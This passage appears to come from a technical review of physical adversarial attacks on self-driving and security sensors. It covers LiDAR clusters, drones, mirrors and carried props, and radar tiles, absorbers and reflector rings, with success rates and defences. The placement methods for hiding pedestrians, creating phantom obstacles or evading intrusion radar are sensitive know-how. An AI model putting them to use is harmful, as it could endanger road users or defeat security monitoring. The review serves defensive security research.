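The search has two steps. Probing tries many random sets of places and keeps those that lower the confidence most. Such a set usually contains places that contribute nothing, so selection removes a few at a time and records how far the confidence recovers. Each place receives the score

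W = exp(L₀ − L(X)) · exp(L(X without the place) − L(X)),

where L₀ is the confidence without any clusters and the second factor is an average over many removals. Suppose a set lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5. If removing place A brings it back to 0.8, A scores exp(0.4) · exp(0.3) ≈ 2.0. If removing place B changes nothing, B scores exp(0.4) ≈ 1.5. The method rebuilds the set from the highest scores downwards and keeps only places that lower the confidence further.

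Zhu and colleagues' attack hid the target car from PIXOR in 93% of 200 KITTI scans, each with one target car. They searched only the space above the car and put four points in each cluster. Over half of the successful attacks needed at most two places. On 100 scans per model, the attack succeeded 89% of the time against F-PointNet, 74% against PointPillars and 71% against VoxelNet. A car counted as hidden when every box overlapping it had a confidence below 0.7. That threshold is high, and some of these cars would presumably have counted as detected under a lower one.

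Zhu and colleagues searched separately for each scan, an easier task than that of Tu and colleagues, whose object had to work on every car. When Zhu and colleagues looked for one set of places that would work everywhere, they needed seven objects and reached 72.7%. They also found that the harmful places differ from street to street.

Small errors in placing the objects hardly mattered. Zhu and colleagues tested this attack alongside their own version of the optimised rooftop object. The table shows how often each attack hid the car.

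| Attack | Unchanged | Moved 15 cm | Moved 20 cm | Distorted by 5 cm | Distorted by 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised rooftop object | 77% | 43% | 40% | 54% | 48% |
| Clusters at searched places | 82% | 78% | 77% | 82% | 82% |

Distorting the optimised object by 10 centimetres lowers the success rate from 77% to 48%, even though the object on the roof is still just as large and strange. This is good evidence that the exact shape of an optimised object matters. The remaining 48% could be the effect of having any object there, but the comparison did not include a plain sphere, so we cannot tell.

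Even if any object will do, its position matters. Zhu and colleagues divided the surroundings of each car into 20-centimetre squares and put random points into the squares with the highest and the lowest scores. Points in the high-scoring squares lowered the detector's confidence, while points in the low-scoring squares raised it slightly. If the mere presence of something unusual confused the detector, both sets of points should have lowered its confidence.

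Most harmful places were around the edges of the car in bird's-eye view, with fewer in the middle of the roof. Zhu and colleagues think this is because points near the edges distort the outline the detector uses to recognise a car. The harmful region also grew with distance, which fits this explanation, since a distant car returns few points and a handful of extra ones can alter its apparent outline.

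### Drones, cardboard and road signs

For a physical test, Zhu and colleagues computed two positions above a car and had a drone hover at each. One drone was too small to return points reliably, so they hung a piece of cardboard under it. Each drone then produced three to five points per scan. A second car, carrying a 64-beam LiDAR, approached the target car from behind and from either side at about 2 metres per second, closing from 30 metres to 5. PIXOR missed the target car in 88.5% of 801 scans. The miss rate was 97% or more at 25 to 30 metres and about 81% at 5 to 10 metres.

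The drone experiment shows that a few laser points in the right place can be enough to fool a detector in real scans. Zhu and colleagues did not test the drones at low-scoring or random locations, so we can't tell how much the location mattered. They show correct detections before the attack but give no detection rate for the same drives without drones. The 801 scans also come from only a few slow drives in two scenes.

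A companion study gives a better physical test of shape. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, attacked models that assign a label such as "vehicle" or "ground" to every laser point. They placed three pieces of cardboard, each at most 30 centimetres across, at computed places near a parked car and drove towards it. Over 70 scans, the average success rate, meaning the share of the car's points that received the label the attacker wanted, was 97.7%. In 54 of the scans, no point of the car kept the label "vehicle".

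They then replaced the cardboard with two traffic signs and a billboard in the same places, and the success rate was 95.8% over 65 scans. The result hardly changed even though the shapes were completely different, which is strong evidence that the exact shape was unimportant. Shifting the cardboard by up to 30 centimetres also made little difference, with a success rate of 96.0%.

Only the digital tests compared computed positions with random ones. On recorded street scenes, clusters at random positions had little effect, while five clusters at computed positions caused about 80% of the car's points to be mislabeled. The physical tests used PointNet, the most vulnerable of the five models in the digital tests. PointASNL, the most robust, mislabeled 62% of the points on the same recordings, compared with 82% for PointNet. The attack's success against PointNet fell from 83% when it had to work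 over 5 consecutive scans to 55% over 30.

### People carrying ordinary things

Objects that pedestrians carry can cover much of their bodies. In *OBJVanish*, Li and colleagues compared this kind of covering with changes to single attributes of a simulated pedestrian. They changed intensity and what they call topology and connectivity, the last two of which mask out parts of the figure in different ways. The table shows how often each detector found the pedestrian in the first of three scenes.

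| Detector | Unaltered | Topology changed | Connectivity changed | Carrying objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 89.6% | 52.1% | 82.4% | 37.6% |
| IA-SSD | 83.6% | 23.4% | 70.8% | 31.7% |
| SAFDNet | 91.0% | 83.6% | 83.3% | 36.1% |
| VoxelNeXt | 83.1% | 82.9% | 73.4% | 26.2% |
| HEDNet | 87.0% | 83.3% | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| PDV | 81.3% | 81.0% | 67.0% | 21.1% |

Changing the topology badly affected PointRCNN and IA-SSD, which work on individual points, but barely affected the other four detectors. Carrying objects sharply reduced detection by all six. Li and colleagues conclude that combinations of objects generalise across detectors, while changes to a single attribute do not.

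The search for harmful combinations varied the verb, the object and the position in each description. The objects included umbrellas, guitar cases, teddy bears and wheelchairs. Descriptions optimised on PointRCNN had an average success rate of 87.7% across six detectors, compared with 71.0% for descriptions chosen at random. Optimising only the verb gave 62.8%, less than random choice. Detectors missed about 13% of unaltered pedestrians in the simulator, though under a slightly different definition of a miss. Most of the increase therefore comes from carrying something at all, and the search adds a further 17 points.

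The object may hide a person mainly by blocking the laser beams that would have reached the body, rather than by being unfamiliar to the detector. Li and colleagues tested this with plain cubes. A cube covering the torso hid the pedestrian in 80.4% of cases, one covering the feet in 78.1% and one covering the head in 52.3%. A detector can hardly recognise a shape that is missing from the scan, so more varied training data would help only in part. In the rooftop attack, by contrast, most of the car's own points stay in the scan.

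Li and colleagues tested ten of the optimised poses outdoors after fine-tuning the detectors on about 5,000 real scans. The success rates were 82% to 91% when people walked towards a 128-beam scanner and 72% to 83% when they walked across its path. With 32 beams, the rates rose to between 91% and 96%. These tests did not include randomly chosen props, so it is unknown whether the search still helped outdoors. They also had no baseline for people carrying nothing, so the rates may include misses that the props did not cause. Chandorkar and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding every object that the detector missed in the unaltered scan.

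### A targeted weakness or an unfamiliar scene?

These results may mean that optimisation finds specific weaknesses that ordinary objects would rarely hit, or that the detectors generalise poorly to scenes unlike their training data and optimisation somewhat increases the failures. Retraining a detector on many random objects should largely fix poor generalisation, but if the weaknesses are specific, a new search should find another one afterwards.

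The retraining experiments gave conflicting results. Tu and colleagues trained PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs, which cut the success rate of newly optimised objects from 77.3% to 14.4%. Zhu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with ten random point clusters around one car in each scan, but their attack still succeeded in 75% of cases. They also tried a training method that rewards the detector for staying confident when points appear around a car's edges. This reduced the rate to 34%, but a longer search raised it again to 59%.

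The difference probably comes from how much freedom the attacker has. A single rooftop shape that has to work on thousands of cars can exploit only weaknesses common to most of them, such as a lack of loaded cars in the training data. A search that starts afresh for every scan can also exploit peculiarities of one car at one distance on one street, and random training examples are unlikely to cover all of those.

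Chandorkar and colleagues favour the second reading. They attribute the vulnerability of LiDAR detectors to memorised "geometric templates" and typical point densities, which work on familiar data but fail when the points deviate from them. This fits the sphere's large effect in CARLA, but they edited points directly and did not test unoptimised objects, so their results cannot show which reading is correct.

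Poor generalisation seems to explain more of the rooftop results, especially when the attacker has the wrong detector or data. It does not explain why a 10-centimetre distortion weakens an optimised object so much, or why extra points in some places make a detector more confident. Explaining those findings requires a weakness tied to particular shapes or places.

An object may not even have to look strange. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li and colleagues generated pedestrian-like figures and penalised any whose overall size or point pattern strayed from those of real pedestrians in nuScenes. They still report high success rates against detectors. The figures existed only as data inserted into recordings. Li and colleagues also used a neural network to measure how natural the point patterns were, so a figure that scored well might still be unusual input for the detector under attack.

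Researchers can also study unfamiliar shapes without an attack. *3D-VField* (2021) introduced CrashD, a set of simulated LiDAR scans for testing detectors trained on ordinary traffic. According to *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023), it contains 46,936 cars, including old, sports and damaged ones. Each damaged car has a repaired counterpart in the same place, so any difference in detection comes from the damage, not the scene. Both papers also use adversarially altered point clouds as training data to help detectors recognise unusual cars that nobody designed to fool them.

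## Can mirrors and other reflective surfaces mislead LiDAR?

A mirror causes an error in the LiDAR measurement itself because it changes where the pulse goes. The scan can then contain points in empty space or a gap where there is a solid surface. A printed pattern only changes the strength of the returning pulse. When cardboard, roof cargo or a carried umbrella fools a detector, the LiDAR has usually measured the object correctly, but the detector misinterprets the points.

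### Where the sensor places a reflected object

A matte surface scatters a laser pulse in all directions, so some of the light reaches the sensor from almost any angle. A flat mirror sends nearly all of it in one direction. If v is the direction of the beam and n the perpendicular to the mirror, both of length 1, the beam continues in the direction

v′ = v − 2(v · n)n.

Unless the beam hits the mirror head-on, it leaves the sensor's line of sight, and a clean mirror may itself return nothing. If the beam then strikes a matte object, part of the scattered light travels back to the sensor by way of the mirror. The sensor knows only the direction in which it sent the pulse and the time until the pulse returned, and it assumes a straight path. If the mirror is a metres from the sensor and the object b metres from the mirror, the measured distance is

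d = c · t / 2 = a + b.

Suppose a mirror stands 10 metres ahead of a LiDAR sensor, turned by 45 degrees, and a box stands 5 metres to the side of the mirror. A pulse that reflects off the mirror travels 15 metres to the box and 15 metres back, which takes about 100 nanoseconds. The sensor therefore records a point 15 metres straight ahead, 5 metres behind the mirror. The box is really 11.2 metres away and 27 degrees to the side. If the sensor also has a direct line of sight to the box, the scan contains the box twice.

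The same calculation applies to every beam that hits the mirror. A point q on the object appears at

q′ = q − 2((q − m) · n)n,

where m is any point on the mirror. The phantom is thus a full-size mirror image of the object, and the mirror's outline limits how much of it the sensor records.

### A hidden cone and a phantom car

*Seeing is Deceiving* reports tests of both effects on a Kia Soul with a 128-beam Ouster LiDAR on its roof. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, with the CenterPoint detector.

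To hide an object, the researchers put a mirror between the stationary car and a traffic cone 50 centimetres tall. Without the mirror, the cone produced a dense cluster of points. With the mirror, these points were missing at all four angles tested, and Autoware marked the cone's position as free space. A matte board would also have blocked the beams to the cone, but it would have shown up as an obstacle. The mirror sent the beams to the road surface instead. An upright mirror doesn't change the height of what it reflects, so the reflected road appears at road level behind the mirror, where the cone stands. The researchers did not test a matte board for comparison, and they did not have the car drive itself towards the hidden cone.

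To make the LiDAR detect an object that wasn't there, they set up mirror tiles at a junction and drove towards them at 8 kilometres per hour. According to *MirrorGuard*, a later paper by an overlapping team, the tiles reflected the approaching car. The detector reported an unknown object with two tiles, a car at 65% confidence with four, and a car at 74% with six. When Autoware was driving, it stopped for the phantom at all three mirror angles tested, but the results don't include a success rate.

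Such confident detections were rare. *MirrorGuard* reports that CenterPoint labelled the phantom a car in only 13 of the 216 scans from these drives that contained it. But Autoware stops the vehicle for any obstacle in its path, whatever the label. In 41 of the 85 scans with the largest mirror, the phantom was on the vehicle's path or within 30 centimetres of it.

The team also reproduced the attack in the CARLA simulator. Autoware stopped in all 20 drives past a mirror and in none of the 20 control drives past the same board with its reflection switched off. Every stop lasted less than two seconds, but when the researchers added a following car with a 1.75-second reaction time, it hit the braking car in all five attack drives.

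### Missing road surface

A real car blocks LiDAR beams from reaching the road behind it, which leaves an empty patch, or shadow, in the scan. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) imitated this shadow with flat mirror sheets on the road, an attack they call Shadow Hack. The sheets reflect the beams away from the sensor, and the detector falsely reports a car at the resulting gap.

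On average, the sheets removed 96.5% to 99.8% of the points that bare asphalt returned, depending on which of five LiDARs was used. Infrared-absorbing cloth worked well on one LiDAR but removed less than 10% of the points at most distances on three others. A mirror is more dependable because it redirects the pulse, whereas the cloth has to weaken the pulse enough that the particular receiver can't detect it.

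The detector's mistake comes from its training data. The people who labelled the KITTI recordings also had camera images, and marked cars that the LiDAR had barely recorded. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no laser points and about a tenth contain ten or fewer. A detector trained on these labels can learn to infer a car from the empty space around it.

In simulation, PointPillars reported a car in every scan at distances from 11 to 21 metres. A confidence of 0.1 was enough to count as a detection, which is low compared with the 0.35 used for the phantom cars above. Kobayashi and colleagues then tested the sheets on a real road, with these rates of false detection:

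| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The attack works on a real sensor, but over a much narrower range than in simulation, where SECOND-IoU failed almost every time between 8 and 23 metres. Each percentage comes from 50 scans by a stationary LiDAR, so the scans at any one distance are nearly repeats of a single measurement.

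The attack's success also depends on the detector and its training data. PointRCNN never reported a false car in simulation. PointPillars resisted the attack when trained on nuScenes or Lyft, two driving datasets that label only objects containing laser points. When the researchers relabelled KITTI in a similar way and retrained PointPillars, the attack became much weaker.

They also propose a simple check that discards any detected box with too few points above the ground. With suitable settings, it rejected the false cars in all 111 scans tested and barely changed PointPillars' average precision on KITTI. Stricter settings occasionally made the LiDAR detector miss real cars, which is foreseeable because distant cars also return few points.

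### Errors in the vehicle's own position

Many robots and some vehicles use LiDAR to work out where they are. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), software aligns each scan with earlier ones and infers the vehicle's movement from the shift between them. *MirrorDrift* describes an attack on this process that uses a swinging mirror.

If both the mirror and the reflected object stay still, the phantom stays still too, and the software can treat it as an ordinary landmark. Turning the mirror by an angle α moves a phantom at distance r from the mirror's axis by

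2 · r · sin α.

For r = 5 metres and a turn of 1 degree, the movement is about 17 centimetres. The software may mistake some of this movement for the vehicle's own, and the errors add up from scan to scan. Very large jumps have less effect because the software discards pairs of points that are too far apart to match.

The researchers first added simulated reflections to recorded scans and tested three SLAM programs, KISS-ICP, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM. The average position error was 0.06 to 0.21 metres without a mirror, 0.43 to 0.55 metres with randomly placed mirrors and 2.29 to 3.31 metres with optimised placement. Even random placement caused average errors above 0.29 metres, the paper's reference value for leaving a lane on an urban road.

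They also measured the mirror's two effects separately. Blocking beams alone caused an error of at most 0.24 metres. Adding phantom points alone caused an error of 2.24 to 3.26 metres, nearly as large as with both effects together.

In an outdoor test, someone swung a full-length mirror by hand as an electric wheelchair with a Hesai AT128 LiDAR drove past. The wheelchair's estimated position was off by 3.46 to 6.03 metres, more than in simulation. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the sensor, whose finer resolution and narrower field of view make the phantom a larger share of the scan. The mirror has to be within a few metres of the route. The experiment covered a single course with a slow vehicle, and it does not show how a car that also uses satellite positioning and wheel sensors would respond.

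### False measurements and misread measurements

An adversarial shape exploits how a detector interprets correct measurements, so retraining the detector can help, as it did against the rooftop objects of Tu and colleagues. Retraining would work poorly against the phantom car, because its points form part of the shape of a real car, and a detector that learned to ignore that shape would also miss real cars. The detector could distinguish the phantom from a real car only by other evidence, such as the mirror in front of the phantom or the phantom's brightness.

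The distinction is especially clear in the SLAM results because the three programs align points geometrically and have no trained object detector to fool. Shadow Hack is a mixed case because the mirror sheet removes measurements, but the detector then infers a false car from the gap. This is why different training labels weaken the attack.

Mirror attacks also differ from firing lasers at the sensor because the false points come from the LiDAR's own pulses. The AT128 can recognise its own pulses and reject foreign ones, but this does not protect against a mirror. *MirrorGuard* applied the tests from two defences against laser injection, CARLO and ADoPT, to 191 real mirror phantoms, and neither test flagged any.

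### Testing for a single bounce

The defence proposed in *MirrorGuard* deletes phantom points before the scan reaches the detector. It searches each scan for flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors and examines the points behind them. If p is the position of such a point relative to the sensor, the line of sight crosses the mirror's plane at λp, where

λ = (m · n) / (p · n).

A λ between 0 and 1 means the plane lies between the sensor and the point. In the box example, λ is 10/15, or about 0.67. If the crossing also falls within the mirror's edges, the sensor cannot have seen the point directly, because a mirror is opaque.

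The filter also checks brightness. The light reflects off the mirror twice, so a mirror with reflectivity ρ leaves ρ² of the original strength, or 81% for ρ = 0.9. The recorded phantoms were far darker, only 14% to 17% as bright as other surfaces at a similar range. Most of that darkness was probably due to the reflected car's own surface, so brightness is a less reliable clue than geometry. Finally, the filter waits until the evidence has persisted over several scans.

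In nine recordings of the original attack, with 224 hand-labelled scans, the filter removed 96.31% of the phantom's points, and 98.30% of the points it removed were phantom points. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other points. Most of those 22.9 million points were nowhere near a suspected mirror, so the error rate behind the mirrors is more informative. There, the filter wrongly removed 48 of 33,906 points, or 0.14%. In the simulated drives, the Autoware car no longer stopped for the phantom, and the car behind no longer hit the Autoware car.

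Trained models can also recognise phantoms, but they depend more on their training examples. LMNet, the best of five, found 98.4% of the phantom points when its training recordings included the same mirror angle, and 50.0% when the angle was outside its training range. The physics-based filter needs no training and found 96.6% on the same recordings.

An attacker who knows how the filter works could look for a brighter object to reflect. Doubling the phantom's brightness reduced the share of its points that the filter removed to 89.3% on the recordings and 81.6% in simulation, although Autoware still did not stop in any of ten simulated drives. The filter can also fail at higher speeds. At 35 kilometres per hour, it missed the phantom in one of five drives at each of two mirror angles, because the phantom appeared in only three scans and the filter needs four.

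Waiting for more scans also delays real measurements. Points in suspicious directions reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 6 metres in 0.73 seconds. On the real recordings, only about 5% of each scan was delayed, but if a pedestrian were in that part of the scene, their points would also reach the detector late.

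The filter handles only phantoms created by a single bounce off a fixed, flat mirror. It does not handle swinging mirrors or hidden objects such as the traffic cone. It also has to find the mirror first. The recorded mirrors were 4 to 13 times as bright as their surroundings, perhaps partly because the tiles were mounted on a white board. The filter still removed 89% of the phantom when three quarters of the mirror's own points were deleted from the recordings, but it would be unable to find a mirror that returned no points at all.

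Ordinary streets contain many reflective surfaces that are not part of an attack. In 459 scans from two public city drives, which passed a row of shop fronts, the filter removed nothing from the car's path. The researchers have not yet tested it specifically on glass facades or wet roads.

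## What kinds of object mislead radar?

Most smooth surfaces reflect automotive radar like a mirror, but few surfaces reflect LiDAR that way. This mirror-like reflection, called specular reflection, happens when a surface's bumps are small compared with the wavelength. A common rule of thumb sets the limit at an eighth of a wavelength, which is about half a millimetre for a 77 GHz radar and a ten-thousandth of a millimetre for a 905-nanometre laser. A metal panel with bumps of a fiftieth of a millimetre therefore scatters a laser pulse in all directions but reflects a radar wave in only one. The radar echo then depends mainly on which way the surface faces and how well it conducts electricity, so a shape that fools a radar detector need not resemble one that fools a LiDAR detector.

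### Flat plates and corner reflectors

An object's radar cross-section is an area: the cross-section of a large metal sphere that would return an equally strong echo. For a flat metal plate of area A that squarely faces the radar, it is

σ = 4πA² / λ²,

where λ is the wavelength. The formula is the product of A and 4πA/λ². The first factor is the area over which the plate intercepts the wave. The second is the gain in echo strength because the plate reflects into a narrow beam instead of scattering evenly in all directions. For a 10-centimetre square and a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, the second factor is about 8,300 and the radar cross-section about 83 square metres. A metal sphere 10 centimetres across has a cross-section of only 0.008 square metres, so the plate's echo is some ten thousand times as strong.

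A small tilt removes most of that echo. If the plate turns by 3 degrees, the reflected beam turns by 6 degrees, and at 20 metres it misses the radar by about 2 metres. The cross-section towards the radar drops to roughly 1 square metre. The same tilt would change the brightness of a matte surface facing a lamp by about a tenth of a percent.

A corner reflector avoids this sensitivity to angle. It consists of three metal plates at right angles to each other, like the corner of a box. Each plate reverses one component of the wave's direction, so after three reflections

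(v_x, v_y, v_z) becomes (−v_x, −v_y, −v_z),

and the wave travels back to the radar from wherever it came. A corner with triangular sides and 10-centimetre edges has a maximum cross-section of about 28 square metres, a third of the flat plate's. But it returns a strong echo over a horizontal span of about 90 degrees, according to Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, a study of radar that forms images from aircraft and satellites.

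A radar wave spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so the received power is proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the object's radar cross-section and R is its distance from the radar. The maximum distance at which the radar can detect the object is therefore proportional to the fourth root of σ. Reducing σ by 99% shortens that distance by only about two thirds.

A car has many reflecting parts, and the radar receives the sum of their waves:

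S = Σ a_n · e^(−4πi·R_n/λ),

where a_n is the amplitude of the wave from part n and R_n its distance. Moving a part by 1 millimetre, a quarter of a wavelength, changes the round trip by half a wavelength. Its wave can then cancel the others where it used to reinforce them. A small metal object can therefore change the echo of a whole car, even when the radar cannot separate the object from the car.

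The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the radar's software extracts measurements from this sum. The first Fourier transform gives range, a second over successive chirps gives speed, and a third across the receiving antennas gives angle. Either a fixed rule or a neural network then determines which echoes count as objects. The main physical experiments with passive objects include attacks on both kinds of detector.

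### MetaWave: absorbing, reflecting and polarising tags

In *MetaWave* (2023), Chen, Li and colleagues placed three kinds of passive tag on or near objects to falsify a radar's measurements. An absorbing tag weakens the object's echo. A reflecting tag produces a stronger echo that masks the object's if the two are too close together for the radar to separate. A polarising tag is a grid of parallel wires that removes more than 90% of the part of the wave oscillating along the wires and lets the rest through. The researchers used it mainly to falsify measurements of angle and speed.

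The attacker in this study knows the radar's frequency and bandwidth, which manufacturers often publish, but not the details of its software. Chen and colleagues therefore call the attack black-box. They simulate the scene and adjust the tag to minimise

‖y − f(S(δ + x))‖²,

where δ describes the scene, x the tag, S the simulated radar signal, f the calculation that turns the signal into a measurement, and y the false measurement that the attacker wants. The method needs only the output of f. In the experiments, f was a standard calculation of range, angle or speed, which an attacker could reasonably guess.

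The attack was tested on a 24 GHz radar module costing under 300 dollars, in 20 indoor and outdoor settings. It succeeded in 97% of trials on range, 96% on angle and 91% on speed. A range trial counted as a success if a real object disappeared, a false one appeared or the reading was off by more than 0.9 metres. The error thresholds for angle and speed were 10 degrees and 0.19 metres per second. The 97% range figure combines hidden objects with misplaced ones, as some of the LiDAR success rates do.

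As a baseline, the researchers positioned tags by hand, using only their understanding of the physics. Fewer than 5% of these attacks on range and angle succeeded, compared with over 99% for optimised tags, but they tried manual placement only twice per setting. In a preliminary test, an absorbing tag in front of a corner reflector 4 metres away erased the reflector's echo, apparently without optimisation. Optimisation may matter less when the tag covers most of the target.

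Chen and colleagues also staged several realistic situations:

| Situation | Aim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rock 3 metres ahead | Hide the rock | 88% |
| Intruder near a fixed surveillance radar | Hide the intruder | 93% |
| Pedestrian ahead, tag in a roadside sign | Hide the pedestrian | 89% |
| Tag hanging from a drone about 1.5 metres ahead | Create a false obstacle | 95% |
| Radar approaching at 1 metre per second | Hide an object | 92% |
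| Radar approaching at 1 metre per second | Falsify an object's angle | 93% |

The "false obstacle" is a real reflector in front of the radar, and the radar can measure its position correctly. The error is mistaking a light tag under a drone for a large solid object. The two are easy to confuse by radar cross-section, since a small metal surface can return as much power as a much larger object.

The short distances also make hiding easier. Chen and colleagues put the absorber's effect at 20 decibels, a hundredfold reduction in power. By the fourth-root rule, an object 4 metres away then returns as weak an echo as the bare object would at 12.6 metres. This could be enough to hide it, because the paper's example settings list a working distance of 10 metres for the victim's radar. Chen and colleagues give the range of a typical car radar as 160 metres, which the same absorber would reduce to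 about 50 metres if it covered the whole object. The radar could still detect the object, but not from 73 metres away, which they give as the stopping distance from 96 kilometres per hour.

The paper tests three possible defences. A handheld radiation detector found almost nothing, as expected, because the tags are passive. A classifier that recognises foreign transmitters by quirks in their signals did little better than guessing, because the echo still came from the victim's own transmitter. A standard noise-dependent detection threshold also failed to expose the attack. The paper argues that adding radars at other frequencies would not help much either, but does not test this.

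### TileMask: a pattern of tilted metal tiles

MetaWave's absorber works only between 18 and 40 GHz, as Zhu, Miao and colleagues point out in *TileMask* (2023), while learned radar detectors in cars normally use higher frequencies such as 77 GHz. Their own attack relies on the angle of metal surfaces, which matters at any radar frequency. Small metal tiles cover part of a car's rear, each leaning at its own angle. They model the amplitude of a tile's echo as

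A = A₀ · exp(−θ² / 2w²),

where A₀ is the greatest possible amplitude, θ the angle between the tile's strongest reflection and the direction back to the radar, and w a measure of how widely the surface scatters. By choosing the angles, the attacker sets how strongly each covered spot contributes to the total echo.

The attack was designed to fool RODNet, a neural network that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in maps of echo strength by distance and direction. It is white-box, but the attacker cannot access the data that the victim's radar records. Zhu and colleagues therefore simulated the target car's echo from a mesh and the echoes of its surroundings from LiDAR point clouds. They adjusted the tile angles to lower RODNet's confidence over many distances, viewing angles, speeds and backgrounds. Between these adjustments, they removed tiles whose echoes had little influence on the result.

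In the main experiment, a car with an automotive radar board on its front drove towards a target car from 20 metres to 2 metres. The researchers made ten drives with the tiles on the target and ten without in each of four places, none of which they had used in the optimisation. RODNet detected the bare car in 95% of 2,243 radar frames and the tiled car in 7% of 2,316. It never detected the tiled car at 8 metres or more, but did in 20% of frames at closer range.

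The controls are better than in most of the LiDAR experiments:

| Alteration to the car | Frames in which RODNet missed it |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Two flat metal boards, random positions and angles | 7% |
| Two flat metal boards, optimised | 30% |
| Tiles, optimised with a general-purpose search | 43% |
| Tiles, optimised with the full method | 93% |

Random boards had almost no effect, although they covered twice the area of the tiles. In the LiDAR tests, by contrast, a plain sphere on the roof often caused much of the damage. The weakness in radar is therefore hardly a general inability to handle unfamiliar metal objects. However, the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tile pattern, because the gap between 43% and 93% comes from a better search that was not used for the optimised flat boards. A panel with the same tiles at random angles would have been a closer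 control.

Moving the tiles by 7 centimetres left the success rate at around 80%. An attack that depended on waves cancelling to within a millimetre would probably fail after such a shift, which suggests that the strength of the echoes matters more than their precise phase. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from RODNet's gradients. The parts of the car that most influence RODNet's confidence are concentrated in a few areas, usually near the parts that reflect most strongly, and the tiles cover these areas.

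The same approach hid a pedestrian who had tiles inside a backpack. RODNet missed the person in 95% of frames, compared with 11% without the tiles. The tiles designed for the original car also worked on a different saloon car on the road, which RODNet missed in 88% of frames. In simulation they hid an SUV in only 38% of frames, presumably because its rear reflects radar differently. Tiles designed for RODNet also succeeded against three other learned detectors in 50% to 72% of frames, so full knowledge of the detector is useful but not essential.

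As a defence, Zhu and colleagues retrained the detectors to rely more evenly on all parts of a car. During training, they randomly changed the strength of the echoes from the most influential parts and penalised the difference in influence between those parts and the rest. In simulation, this reduced the attack's average success on RODNet from 92% to 34%. Its average success on the other three retrained detectors was between 30% and 46%. Zhu and colleagues do not report whether retraining made the detectors worse at finding ordinary cars.

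### Hiding an intruder by raising the detection threshold

TileMask exploits what a neural network has learned. A more recent attack exploits a simple formula. In *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection* (2025), Akinwale, Gao and colleagues studied radars that guard a building or a border. Such a radar sorts echoes into cells by range and speed and reports an object where a cell is much stronger than its surroundings. The threshold is

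threshold = N · (P^(−1/N) − 1) · I_avg,

where N is the number of surrounding cells, I_avg their average strength and P the acceptable rate of false alarms. The rule lets the radar adapt to noise, but it also means that strong echoes near an object make the object harder to detect.

The attack surrounds the intruder with corner reflectors on a rotating ring. Rotation gives the reflectors different speeds as well as different ranges, so their echoes fall into different cells. The reflectors would normally be easy to detect, but they can hide each other. With the researchers' settings of N = 56 and P = 0.00001, each reflector in the surrounding cells raises the threshold by about 23% of its own strength. Five equal reflectors raise it by about 114% of the strength of one, which is enough to hide a sixth of the same strength.

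In practice the attack worked only part of the time. In ten runs, the researchers drove a robot from 15 metres to 10 metres away from a radar operating at 61 to 61.5 GHz. The radar detected the bare robot in every frame, but with the reflectors added, it reported no moving object in 44% of frames. For a person carrying the ring, the figure was 15%, or 39% when the person also wore an absorber on the chest. This increase shows that absorbers can help an attacker at frequencies well above MetaWave's range.

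Hiding in 44% of frames would not get an intruder past a guard who checks every alarm, because the radar recorded 40 frames per second and still detected something about 22 times a second. The attacker also has to know the radar's position, resolution and threshold settings, and for some resolutions the researchers found no arrangement that worked.

Replacing the average of the surrounding cells with their median nearly eliminated the attack, because a few strong reflectors barely change the median. Akinwale and colleagues warn that an attacker who could fill more of the cells might still succeed. They also note that the intruder remained easy to recognise in the full map of echoes, and suggest replacing the threshold with a neural network. A network would remove the threshold's weakness but could introduce the one that TileMask exploits.

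### How the evidence compares with LiDAR

There have been far fewer physical experiments on radar than on LiDAR. Several groups have tested shapes against different LiDAR sensors and detectors, and some have published results that limit or contradict earlier ones. For radar on the road, the evidence from passive objects comes mostly from MetaWave and TileMask, which share four authors. Each study used a single type of radar, and neither attacked the complete radar system of a car on sale. Chen and colleagues say that they did not test professional products.

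TileMask is nevertheless a strong experiment by the standards of this field. Its 40 drives with tiles are much better evidence than the single drive past a printed object that Cao and colleagues used to test LiDAR-Adv. Another group still needs to repeat the experiment at higher speeds and with a production radar that tracks objects over time.

There is even less physical evidence for attacks on synthetic-aperture radar. An aircraft or satellite transmits from successive positions along its path, and software combines the echoes in phase, as if one very long antenna had received them. This produces a detailed image of the ground, in which neural networks can identify vehicles. Lemeire and colleagues found that many papers describe "physical" attacks on these networks, but that all of them simulated the physical part instead of placing reflectors on the ground and recording them from the air.

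Their own attack, SAIPAS, is also a simulation. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knew the direction from which the radar would look and could point the reflectors accordingly. SAIPAS drops this assumption and chooses the positions and orientations Θ of several corner reflectors on and around a vehicle to solve

maximise over Θ: (1/N) · Σ L(f(O_n + R_n(Θ)), l).

Here O_n is a radar image of the vehicle from direction n, R_n(Θ) is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same direction, f is the classifier, l is the correct label and L is the classification error. Averaging over directions also kept the 2017 turtle misclassified from many sides. Four reflectors that each cover about 90 degrees can together cover the full circle.

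With four reflectors and full knowledge of the classifier, the attack fooled AConvNet, a network designed for such images, in 69.1% of cases. The vehicle images are real recordings from the 1990s, and the model of a single corner reflector uses a method that agreed closely with measurements. The weak point is that the formula simply adds two images, which leaves out waves that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle, and reflectors that block part of the vehicle from the radar. A field test would include both effects.

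### Surfaces that change the signal

All the objects so far are passive, in the sense that they only reflect or absorb the radar's wave. A stationary passive object cannot change the wave's frequency, and automotive radar calculates range from frequency. An electronic device that returns the signal with an additional shift of Δf changes the apparent range by

ΔR = c · T · Δf / (2B).

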